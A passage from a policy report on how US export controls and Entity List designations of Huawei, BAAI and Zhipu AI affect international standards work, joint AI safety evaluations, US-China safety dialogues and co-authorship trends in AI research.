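Qingqing Chen's 2023 dissertation, *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions*, comes closest to measuring the effect. Chen studied one international standards organisation and found that the restrictions on Huawei reduced American companies' influence on standards relative to Huawei's. She called the result surprising, because the restrictions were meant to protect American technology. One possible explanation is that the rules limited what American companies could tell Huawei but did not stop Huawei from making proposals. However, American companies' relative influence could have fallen without any drop in their attendance, either because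 they won fewer arguments or because Huawei put more effort into its proposals.

Chen's *Who steps into the void?* also looks at companies that were neither American nor Huawei. It argues that some of them gain influence when contact between the two main groups breaks down, depending partly on their technical abilities. A standard may therefore still be finished on time, but with different people deciding what it contains. In AI safety, such third parties would be only a partial substitute. European or Japanese experts can draft a testing method, but American companies have built many of the most capable models and know from their own tests how those models fail.

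The 2020 exemption covered only Huawei and its affiliates, and American restrictions on other Chinese companies also affected firms outside the United States. The O-RAN Alliance is a young group that writes specifications for mobile networks. In 2021 the Finnish equipment maker Nokia temporarily stopped making technical contributions to it, apparently because of three of the group's Chinese members, according to Light Reading's *O-RAN Alliance made safer for US firms in controversial new rules*. Nokia has a large American business, so it had reason to worry about American rules.

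There is less evidence of a recovery. The Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade body, wrote that the 2022 rule "effectively addresses the concerns" it and its members had raised (TIA (2023)). But six of the nine relevant comments to the Bureau on that rule said export controls were still discouraging participation. One organisation expected its legal department to forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed party might be present, unless the Bureau widened the exemption. Another said the 2022 rule had already reduced its compliance work.

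The 2024 rule addressed most of the remaining complaints and included a request for comments on whether it had removed the barriers. To find out whether companies came back, researchers would have to count their technical proposals before 2019, between 2019 and 2024, and afterwards, in groups with and without listed members. The Huawei case is good evidence that a listing can reduce the listing country's own participation, but weaker evidence that an exemption restores it. The complaints do suggest that a vague or narrow exemption leaves many companies unwilling to risk participating.

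### AI safety standards written outside the recognised bodies

Much AI safety testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Universities, companies and non-profits write many of them without going through SC 42 or IEEE. The 2020 exemption would have excluded most of this work because it required a recognised kind of organisation. The July 2024 text has no such requirement and covers any document that provides, for common and repeated use, "rules, guidelines, technical or other characteristics for products ...".

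A written method for testing AI models fits this definition well, whoever writes it. If an American university, a British non-profit and BAAI drafted such a method together and planned to publish it, the exemption should apply to the information they exchanged for that purpose. BAAI was added to the Entity List eight months after the rule, but the rule also covers organisations listed later. A set of questions alone is less certain to qualify, because a lawyer might call it research data. The drafters would be safer if they attached a written procedure for using the questions and scoring the answers.

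The exemption could also permit sharing secret test questions, which the ordinary exclusion for published information does not cover. The standard itself must be published or intended for publication, but the exemption does not expressly require publishing everything shared while writing or applying it. It also covers "conformity assessment", or checking whether a product meets a standard. An evaluator could therefore argue that she may show BAAI confidential questions while they apply a published testing standard together.

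In a similar case, one commenter on the 2022 rule described "plugfests", confidential events where competitors test unreleased products against each other, and asked the Bureau to cover them. The Bureau said it agreed with most of the comments in that group but did not mention plugfests in its answer. A cautious evaluator would want a written opinion before relying on the argument.

Other kinds of safety work probably fall outside the exemption:

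- **Methods for members only.** If a few AI companies share a testing method among themselves and don't intend to publish it, the exemption does not apply. A membership fee is acceptable, provided that any interested person can pay it and join.
- **Warnings about new dangers.** One commenter complained that its organisation was missing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents, because sharing such information did not count as standards work. The 2024 definition still does not mention it. A warning to BAAI about a newly found way around a model's safeguards would have the same problem, unless the finding was already public or was about to be.
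- **More sensitive technology.** Apart from some cryptography, the exemption covers only technology and software that the regulations control lightly or not at all by name. Ordinary evaluation code probably qualifies. Model weights would probably not qualify if Commerce revived the specific control on them that it dropped in 2025.
- **Talk about other subjects.** The Bureau explained in 2022 that a one-on-one discussion unrelated to the standard still needs a licence if it releases controlled technology.

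The exemption also applies only under the export regulations. If the National Science Foundation's planned ban takes effect, a professor whose NSF award funds work on a standard with BAAI might have to ask whether that work counts as collaboration.

### Listed organisations in AI standards

A listing does not remove a Chinese organisation from SC 42, because the member is China rather than the organisation. China's national body could send an expert from Huawei or BAAI, who would speak as part of the Chinese contribution. In an IEEE group with company members, a listed company would take part under its own name.

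This makes it hard to see whether other members avoid listed organisations. According to the 2024 rule, people in standards work generally know which country a proposal comes from, but not which companies the participants work for. An American delegate may therefore sit beside a listed company's employee without knowing it. A cautious company that cannot tell which participants to avoid may stay away from the whole meeting. That would be worse for safety cooperation than avoiding one company, because the cautious company would also lose contact with the unlisted experts in the room.

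The Bureau considered AI specifically only once during these changes, in 2022, when it asked whether the exemption was wide enough for the United States to keep its place in standards for AI and several other fields. In its summary, the Bureau grouped the replies under seven topics, none of which was AI, and described no company that left an AI committee because of a listed member. The comments predate the listing of Zhipu AI and BAAI in 2025, so they cannot show how members have treated those two since. The companies that withdrew in 2019 were worried about telecommunications and computer hardware, where Huawei was a major contributor with valuable patents. It is uncertain whether people react the same way to a research institute that publishes its models.

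The rule is at least clearer for AI committees today than it was for telecommunications committees in 2019. An American expert who wants to discuss a draft testing standard with BAAI's staff can rely on a written exemption, whereas ANSI had to argue that the regulations never applied.

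## Joint evaluations and safety dialogues since the listings

Listing a laboratory could obstruct joint evaluations of AI models more than other kinds of safety cooperation, because the partners may have to share code, secret test questions or access to a model. But China was not formally part of the main international programme of joint tests when the United States listed Zhipu AI and BAAI in early 2025, so there was almost no joint testing for the listings to end. Safety dialogues with Chinese scientists have continued since then, mostly through Chinese organisations that do not appear to be on the lists.

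### What the partners have to share

The partners first need a common set of test questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemical procedures that could make either useful or dangerous substances. Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. It withholds the questions from developers so that they cannot train their models to pass.

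A Chinese institute that joined such a test would have to see the questions, and the Americans would have to trust it not to pass them to a developer. If the institute were BAAI, the Americans might also need an export licence.

Testers also need access to the model. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often give the American testing centre versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that it can see what the model can do. The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow tests in classified settings. Secrecy rules would keep a Chinese institute out of those tests even if it were not on a list.

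Listing matters in less secret cases. A company could let BAAI test a private model by querying it over the internet, but would need a licence to give BAAI the weights.

The partners must then agree on how to score the answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to dangerous questions 5% of the time. One institute asks each question once and reports a failure rate of about 5%. Another asks each question ten times and counts the question as failed if any answer is harmful, so it reports about 40%. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think the institutes had tested different models.

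American and Chinese institutes may also disagree about which model answers count as failures. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a testing platform run by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The platform checks models for violent content and gender bias, but also for "public order and morality". A separate Chinese standard includes tests for political control over what a model writes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the Chinese word for "safety", 安全, also means "security". Taking BAAI off the Entity List would not settle these differences.

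The two sides would probably agree most easily that a model should not help anyone build a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers, but these are also the subjects on which each has the most to hide. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing a model's weapons knowledge or hacking ability can require a lot of specialist knowledge, which a partner would then learn. Tests for false or biased answers mostly avoid this problem.

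Secure evaluation environments may eventually help with some of these difficulties. One partner supplies the questions, the other supplies the model, and the computer returns the scores without letting either partner read the other's input. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials that kept test data private. According to Edwards, the American centre began working on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026. If BAAI were a partner, lawyers would still have to decide whether placing a file where BAAI could use it but not read it counts as a transfer.

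### The security case, and subjects that carry less risk

The US government has reasons to restrict this work besides suspicion of any one institute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On that view, safety research that helps a Chinese developer catch up could make the United States less safe.

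Bucknall and colleagues describe four kinds of risk in working with a rival on AI safety. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, or it may help the rival more than the leader. It may reveal secrets outside AI, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks that researchers need to know about to estimate what an AI attack could do. Finally, a partner may use the project to do harm, by hiding a flaw in shared software or misusing shared computers.

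The second risk, which is easy to underestimate, is that teaching a partner evaluation techniques also teaches it how to get more out of its own models. Evaluators try to get the best performance they can out of a model, because a weak attempt may miss a dangerous ability. One technique, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks.

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety work against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software.

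| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

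Protocols score best because they mostly contain knowledge that all sides already have. Countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident, for instance, without showing each other their models. The main danger is that governments and companies sometimes push for standards that suit their own interests.

Verification is well suited to cooperation because the parties can decide beforehand what they will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with agreed sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in an AI data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a country that helped build the checking equipment could hide a flaw that let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also describe methods for checking the use of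 computing power as early-stage, so cooperation would have to start with research.

In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. However, the US government made that decision itself, whereas a university scientist who wants to share an unpublished safety tool with BAAI has to ask the government first.

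The paper's ratings are judgements by the researchers who wrote it, not measurements. They cover only the risks of each kind of work, not the benefits, so a low-risk project could also be nearly useless. Some of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in cooperation because it runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But the paper rates joint evaluations, which many supporters of cooperation want, among the riskier areas.

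Bucknall and colleagues sort cooperation by subject, whereas the Entity List restricts it by partner. An American may need a licence to send BAAI an unpublished test for biased answers, but may not need one to explain a sensitive testing technique to an unlisted Chinese university. If the risk depends mainly on the subject, the Entity List will block some harmless work and allow some risky work.

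Restricting partners also has advantages. An export-control office can check a name in minutes, but it needs an expert to judge what a project might reveal. If BAAI does work for the Chinese military, as the Commerce Department claims, even a harmless joint project could give it useful contacts. The government can restrict partners and still exempt some kinds of work, as it did for standards work with Huawei and other listed organisations. It could also exempt open research on verification, where the security case against cooperation is weakest.

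### The network of safety institutes

Government institutes run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

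The network presented its first joint test at its opening meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led the testing of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. Bucknall and colleagues note that the testers used software two members had already built, Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*.

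In 2025 members published a second test, which covered two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. A third exercise that year tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for problems such as leaking private information. All three were mainly trials of testing methods, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to test models consistently than of how dangerous the models were.

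China did not take part as a member in any of these tests. The listings would have posed little legal obstacle in the first two, because anyone could download the models and the testing software. Even BAAI could have run the same questions on the same models, provided the organisers published the questions. Chinese testers could have been especially useful in the second exercise, because judging a model's answers in Mandarin takes people who know the language and culture well.

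DigiChina records that China was not among the countries that committed in Seoul in May 2024 to building the network. China was not a member when the network first met that November, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. The United States added Zhipu AI to the Entity List two months after that meeting and BAAI four months after it, so neither listing can have caused China's original exclusion.

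Observers had other explanations. China may have been slow to set up a national institute, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries. Chinese officials may also have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not establish which of these was right.

The first explanation became weaker in February 2025, when China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its equivalent of a safety institute. But the network still had the same ten members in July 2026. BAAI's place in the association could have made the American government more reluctant to admit China, but there is no direct evidence for this, and the network could have dealt with Tsinghua University, the association's main contact, instead. Before BAAI was listed, DigiChina predicted that opposition to Chinese participation would continue because the DeepSeek models had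 increased the sense of competition.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice in evaluation. The guide is public, so BAAI or any other Chinese institute can follow it. This would be limited coordination, because institutes outside the network have no vote on its methods.

China's own institutional arrangements would also make joint testing difficult. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, explains that several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI and that the country has no central safety body. Many of China's best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models. A foreign partner's Chinese counterpart might therefore be able to offer expertise but no unreleased model to test.

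### Who took part before and after

The table covers the main contacts on AI safety between Chinese and Western organisations, apart from academic papers and conferences. The last column describes the role of organisations now on an American list.

| Contact | Date | Chinese participants or hosts | Listed organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing | March 2024 | BAAI | BAAI, a year before its listing |
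| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | Zhipu AI | Zhipu AI, eight months before its listing |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, Paris launch | February 2025 | Eight institutions | BAAI, six weeks before its listing |
| Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Tsinghua scholars on the planning committee | None on that committee |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai | July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | None among the hosts |
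| Visit to OpenAI | October 2026 | Concordia AI | None known |
| Government dialogue on AI | September to November 2026 | Chinese government | None known |

*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended five Chinese institutions as partners for foreign safety institutes. It chose BAAI for international cooperation and judged that BAAI's main contribution to AI safety was probably bringing people together. For evaluations, it preferred CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had built a widely used testing platform and a set of safety questions covering chemical, biological and cyber weapons.

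This work included the first three International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which BAAI was closely involved, and safety forums at two of BAAI's annual conferences. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spoke at one of these forums. At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists identified verification as a subject their countries could work on together.

Other organisations can take over as hosts fairly easily. The change of hosts for the Shanghai dialogue shows that the dialogues could continue in China without BAAI, though it is poor evidence that anyone was avoiding BAAI. A new host may still lack the contacts with foreign scientists that BAAI's staff had built up over several years.

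The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, a month after BAAI's listing. It sets out research priorities for assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. It also identifies work that competitors could share to their mutual benefit, an idea close to Bucknall and colleagues' argument. The planning committee included Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Senior Chinese and Western scientists could therefore still agree on a research agenda soon after the listing. However, agreeing on an agenda does not require exchanging code or models, so it does not show whether joint research survived.

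The association has kept BAAI connected to the official Chinese side of this work. Its other founders are the state research centres CAICT and CCID, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua. A foreign institute can approach CAICT about evaluations and Tsinghua about policy. In February 2025 DigiChina could not tell who led the association or whether it would have its own staff, so dealing directly with its members may be easier.

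Zhipu AI is harder to replace than BAAI because it builds its own models. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to assess the dangers of their models, decide what level of risk would be unacceptable and say what they would do if a model reached it. The listing does not stop Zhipu from keeping these promises. Each company applies the commitments to its own models, so they are mostly coordination.

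A joint test of an unreleased Zhipu model would be harder. Most of the information would go from Zhipu to the foreign tester, and the Entity List does not restrict transfers in that direction. But if the model ran on Zhipu's computers, the tester would have to send Zhipu its secret questions. It might need a licence to do so, and the questions would no longer be secret either way. Another Chinese company could volunteer its own model, but the tester would learn little about Zhipu's from it.

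Chinese bodies can do some of this work at home. Bucknall and colleagues mention voluntary safety commitments that CAICT organised and several leading Chinese developers signed. Such commitments may make Chinese models safer, but foreign scientists would still need a way to check whether the companies keep them.

Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, has also handled some of the contact. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, relays a Politico report that a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026 and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Concordia does not appear to be on any of the American lists.

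The American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow its development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia can describe what Chinese developers think, but it cannot commit them to anything or open their models to inspection. Its visit replaced some of the conversations Americans might have had directly with Zhipu or BAAI, but not a joint test, and nobody has reported that the two sides planned one.

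### Talks between the governments

Official talks and the American lists both grew in 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little further cooperation on AI followed the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what are probably the same talks as the first AI dialogue between the countries, but the previous American administration held one in Geneva in 2024.

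Later that month the two presidents met in Washington, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and announced a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue's next meeting was due by November. According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), this apparently meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, not a separate session for technical experts.

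Bessent had expected the November talks to include "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). That would have been the first official step towards common evaluations. But when the presidents met on 19 November, the main result Bessent reported was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump said they had also agreed that at least minimal safeguards were needed, but when an interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (the Romanian outlet Realitatea, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

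Listed organisations apparently did not take part in these talks. Sun Chenghao, who works at the Tsinghua policy centre that is on the Pentagon's research list, commented on the dialogue as an outsider. He told AFP in May that the two governments could share experience in managing AI's effects on society, and suggested that they discuss advanced chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

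The timing suggests that restrictions do not make official safety talks impossible. The Pentagon extended its research list in July 2026, and the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents still met, for the third time that year, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They might have agreed on more without the restrictions. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, and he attributed the difficulty to competition over AI, not to the lists.

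Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to warn each other about accidents but not to work together on technology. A government can only warn of accidents it knows about, and Delo reports that no federal law requires American AI companies to tell the government about them. EconoTimes reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel.

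Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need technical staff, who could come from existing safety institutions. The American staff could come from the testing centre, which has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. If China gave the job to its AI safety association, BAAI's experts might receive American warnings. The exemption for standards work probably would not cover those warnings, so either the two governments would have to keep BAAI's staff out of the channel, or Washington would have to authorise the warnings before an emergency.

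## What co-authorship counts show

Joint tests and safety dialogues between Chinese and Western organisations are few enough to list individually, but researchers publish thousands of joint papers a year, which makes it possible to track collaboration over decades and compare pairs of countries. Most studies of joint papers find that American and Chinese scientists collaborated more and more until about 2019 and have collaborated less since. But the result depends heavily on the counting method, and very little of the evidence is about AI safety.

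### How a paper comes to count as joint

A paper counts as joint if its authors list institutions in both the United States and China, whatever their nationality. If a Chinese citizen at Stanford writes a paper with an American at MIT, it is not joint. If the Chinese scientist then moves to Tsinghua and they write another, that paper is joint. Scientists who leave the United States for China can therefore raise the count, at least while they keep working with old colleagues.

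A paper with a single author can count as a US-China collaboration if that author has posts in both countries. The number of researchers with both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis for the journal Nature cited by Scientific American. Some of them gave up a real job in one country, but others may have dropped an honorary title that had involved little contact. Dropping such a title lowers the count of joint papers even though hardly any cooperation has ended.

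Researchers also have to decide how much credit each country gets for a joint paper. If three authors work in Beijing and one in Boston, full counting gives China and the United States one paper each, while fractional counting gives China three quarters of a paper and the United States one quarter. Most of the studies below use full counting, so a paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for each of the three pairs of countries. Full counts of joint papers tend to rise for all countries as teams grow and spread over more countries.

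The choice of database matters more for AI than for most subjects because much AI research appears in preprints and conference papers. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, built its history of the field from 106,622 papers given at 13 conferences. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (Wagner and Cai, 2022) used Web of Science, a commercial index, and counted only articles and reviews, which leaves out preprints and probably most conference papers. Web of Science also treats Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so a paper by authors in Boston and Hong Kong does not count as a joint paper with China. OpenAlex, a free database, includes preprints and conference papers but may contain more errors.

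Finally, papers appear months or years after the decision to work together. A journal article from 2019 may report a project that began in 2016 or 2017. AI conferences publish faster, but a study still takes months, and databases take more time to record it. If BAAI's listing in March 2025 stopped American groups from starting projects with the institute, most of the missing papers would have appeared in 2026 or 2027.

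### One set of papers, five answers

Suppose American and Chinese scientists write 100 joint papers in one year and 120 a few years later. Over the same period, China's total output rises from 1,000 papers to 2,000, and America's from 1,000 to 1,200. These numbers are invented, but Chinese output has in fact grown much faster than American output.

| Measure | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
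|---|---|---|---|
| Number of joint papers | 100 | 120 | Up 20% |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 10% | 10% | None |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 6% | Down 40% |
| Joint papers divided by the square root of the product of the two totals | 0.100 | 0.077 | Down about 23% |
| Joint papers as a share of all papers with an author in either country | 5.3% | 3.9% | Down about 26% |

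The fourth measure adjusts for the size of both countries by dividing the number of joint papers by the square root of the product of the two countries' totals. In the later year, this is 120 divided by the square root of 2,000 × 1,200 (about 1,549), or about 0.077. The fifth measure is similar, but divides the number of joint papers by the number of papers the two countries wrote in all, counting each joint paper once (120 out of 3,080).

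Three of the five measures in this example fall only because Chinese scientists wrote many more papers without American partners, which can happen without anyone ending a collaboration. A falling share can therefore mean either that cooperation did not keep pace with research or that people withdrew, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

The best measure depends on the question. We need the number of joint papers to know how many chances American and Chinese scientists have to learn from each other, and the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors to know how much Chinese science depends on American partners. We need one of the last two measures, or a more elaborate one, to judge whether two countries cooperate less than we would expect from their size.

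China published 42,524 AI articles in 2022 and the United States published 12,642, according to the US National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES, 2024). If the two countries had 2,000 joint papers (another invented number), these would be about 16% of American output but less than 5% of Chinese output. A commentator could therefore call the two systems closely linked or nearly separate, depending on which percentage they cited.

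### The fall in science as a whole

Wagner and Cai compared the United States, China and the European Union, including Britain, from 2016 to 2021. American-Chinese papers fell from 2.71% of the world's papers in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021, a drop of about 13%. Papers with American co-authors fell from 12% to 8% of China's papers over the whole period, a drop of a third. The second drop is larger partly because China's output was growing every year, as in the invented example. The share of China's papers with European co-authors did not fall.

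Computer science, which includes most AI research, was one of the fields where American-Chinese papers made up the largest share of the world total. That share also fell between 2020 and 2021, while the Chinese-European share grew. Wagner and Cai collected their data on 28 January 2022, before the index had recorded all papers from 2021. Because they report shares, the missing papers would distort the result only if joint papers reached the index later than other papers.

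*Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) used the last measure in the table above, a "distance" between countries, calculated from papers in OpenAlex. The distance is 1 minus the joint papers' share of all papers by either country, so it would be 0 if the countries wrote every paper together and 1 if they wrote none together. Kitajima and Okamura avoided plain counts because these lack a property of distances on a map, where the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. Grouping countries with a measure that lacks this property can give misleading results.

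By this measure, the United States and China moved closer quickly after 2000, especially in the early 2010s. From 2019, the distance between them grew or stopped shrinking, most clearly in the natural sciences, which in this study include computer science. Kitajima and Okamura found no such reversal for any other pair among the United States, China, Japan, Britain and the EU. The reversal does not by itself show that there were fewer joint papers, because the distance can grow when only China's total output grows, as in the invented example.

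Kitajima and Okamura therefore also followed people. They recorded where the most productive scientists in each field worked each year. If a scientist had a post in one country one year and in another the next, they counted this as a flow of knowledge from the first country to the second. In the natural sciences, the flows from China to the United States and from the United States to China each rose from under 20% of all flows among the five in 2001 to over 30% in 2018. The flow from China to the United States then fell, while the flow the other way went up and down. This agrees with the results for papers, but the software could handle only 199 scientists at a time, and very productive scientists may not be typical.

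Researchers disagree about when US-Chinese co-authorship peaked. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, dates the peak to 2019 for research on critical technologies and adds that the United States was still China's largest partner. *Scientific American* describes an analysis presented in Beijing in which the decline began after 2017. Both dates could be right if the earlier one refers to the joint share of all papers and the later one to the number of joint papers. The share starts to fall once joint papers grow more slowly than other papers, which may be years before the number falls.

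### Joint papers on AI

The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together over the previous decade, more than those in any other two countries. The data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, summarises a study by Daniel Hook, head of the research technology company Digital Science. Using data from 2000 to 2024, Hook found that China was the strongest AI research partner of the United States, Britain and the EU.

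These rankings and totals are compatible with a decline. The strongest partner in 2024 may have been an even stronger one in 2019. A total in the tens of thousands, or roughly 4,600 joint papers a year, is also too large to show what happens to one institute. If BAAI had written 20 of those papers a year and lost every American co-author after its listing, the national count would have fallen by less than 0.5%.

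For the trend, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the longest series. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications from Web of Science for the years 2000 to 2025, in a paper in the journal Science and Public Policy, and divided the period into four phases:

- From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with one centre.
- From 2010 to 2016, China rose and became a second centre.
- From 2017 to 2021, collaboration reached its peak while political tension grew.
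- From 2022 to 2025, the network split along strategic lines.

Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China that the American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that researchers were forming two clusters, one around each country. According to the paper, China publishes the most, but the United States keeps more influence through its position in the network. The fourth phase began three years before the United States listed Zhipu AI and BAAI.

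An earlier article by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, also found that joint AI papers peaked in 2019 and then declined slightly. Perrault, an expert quoted in the article, was unsure whether the decline was real or the database lacked recent papers. Zhang's series continues for six years after the peak, which makes missing papers a less likely explanation.

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, date the separation much earlier. Using nearly two million AI papers from OpenAlex, they compare each pair of countries' actual number of joint papers with the number expected if countries chose partners at random. Their random model keeps each country's total number of international collaborations and its number of partner countries the same on average.

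Plain co-authorship counts can understate a partner's importance to a country with few international collaborations. In 2021, Tunisia wrote 52 AI papers with France, and Italy wrote 198. But France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations that year and only about 5% of Italy's 3,630, so it was a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

Between 2000 and 2021, the number of American-Chinese AI papers grew, but it fell further and further below the model's prediction. Gallo and colleagues express this gap in standard deviations, which tends to make it widen as the numbers grow, even if the real figure stays at, say, 80% of the predicted one. To check whether this explained the result, they corrected for the variation in the model, and the divergence became stronger. A second kind of random model gave similar results.

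Some of the American-Chinese gap may be part of a general pattern among large research countries, so it should not be treated as a measure of hostility. Gallo and colleagues found that, by this method, the countries that write the most AI papers are mostly moving apart from one another. These include the most productive EU countries, which have not blacklisted each other's laboratories. Large research countries seem to work less with each other than their size predicts and more with smaller neighbours.

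#### Joint papers at NeurIPS

The most recent count, in WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, covers papers presented at NeurIPS, the conference that later told authors from sanctioned institutions not to participate. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers had authors from institutions in both the US and China, and in 2025, 141 of 5,290 did. The number rose by 5%, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

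WIRED reasonably called this level fairly constant. Chance could easily produce both the increase of seven papers and the small fall in the share, and two years are too few to show a trend. The reporter, Will Knight, had OpenAI's Codex write a script that searched the author fields for American and Chinese institutions. He checked as many results by hand as he could and warned that such models make surprisingly stupid mistakes, so the count may be off by a few papers in either direction.

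By this count, Ren Mengye's impression that there were very few collaborations between the countries, if any, is too pessimistic for NeurIPS, although 3% is a small share for the two largest producers of AI research. The 2025 figure is of little use for judging the effect of BAAI's listing. Authors submitted those papers in May 2025, less than two months after the listing, so most of the work must have begun before it.

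Some of the 141 papers may also come from people who have moved. Katherine Gorman, a spokesperson for NeurIPS, told WIRED that students often keep working with their advisers long after leaving the university. When a doctoral student in California takes a job in Shanghai, the last papers from the thesis may count as American-Chinese collaboration. Such papers show that an existing working relationship continued after the move, but not that researchers in the two countries are starting new projects.

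### Why the findings can all be right

The table compares the studies that follow joint papers over time.

| Study | Papers | Years | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cai | All science, Web of Science | 2016–2021 | Share of world papers and of Chinese papers | Down after 2019 |
| Kitajima and Okamura | Natural sciences, OpenAlex | 1970–2021 | Share of papers by either country | Closer until 2018, then further apart |
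| Gallo and colleagues | AI, OpenAlex | 2000–2021 | Number compared with a random model | More papers, but further below prediction |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI, Web of Science | 2000–2025 | Structure of the collaboration network | Peak in 2019, then a split |
| WIRED | NeurIPS | 2024–2025 | Number and share | Number slightly up, share slightly down |

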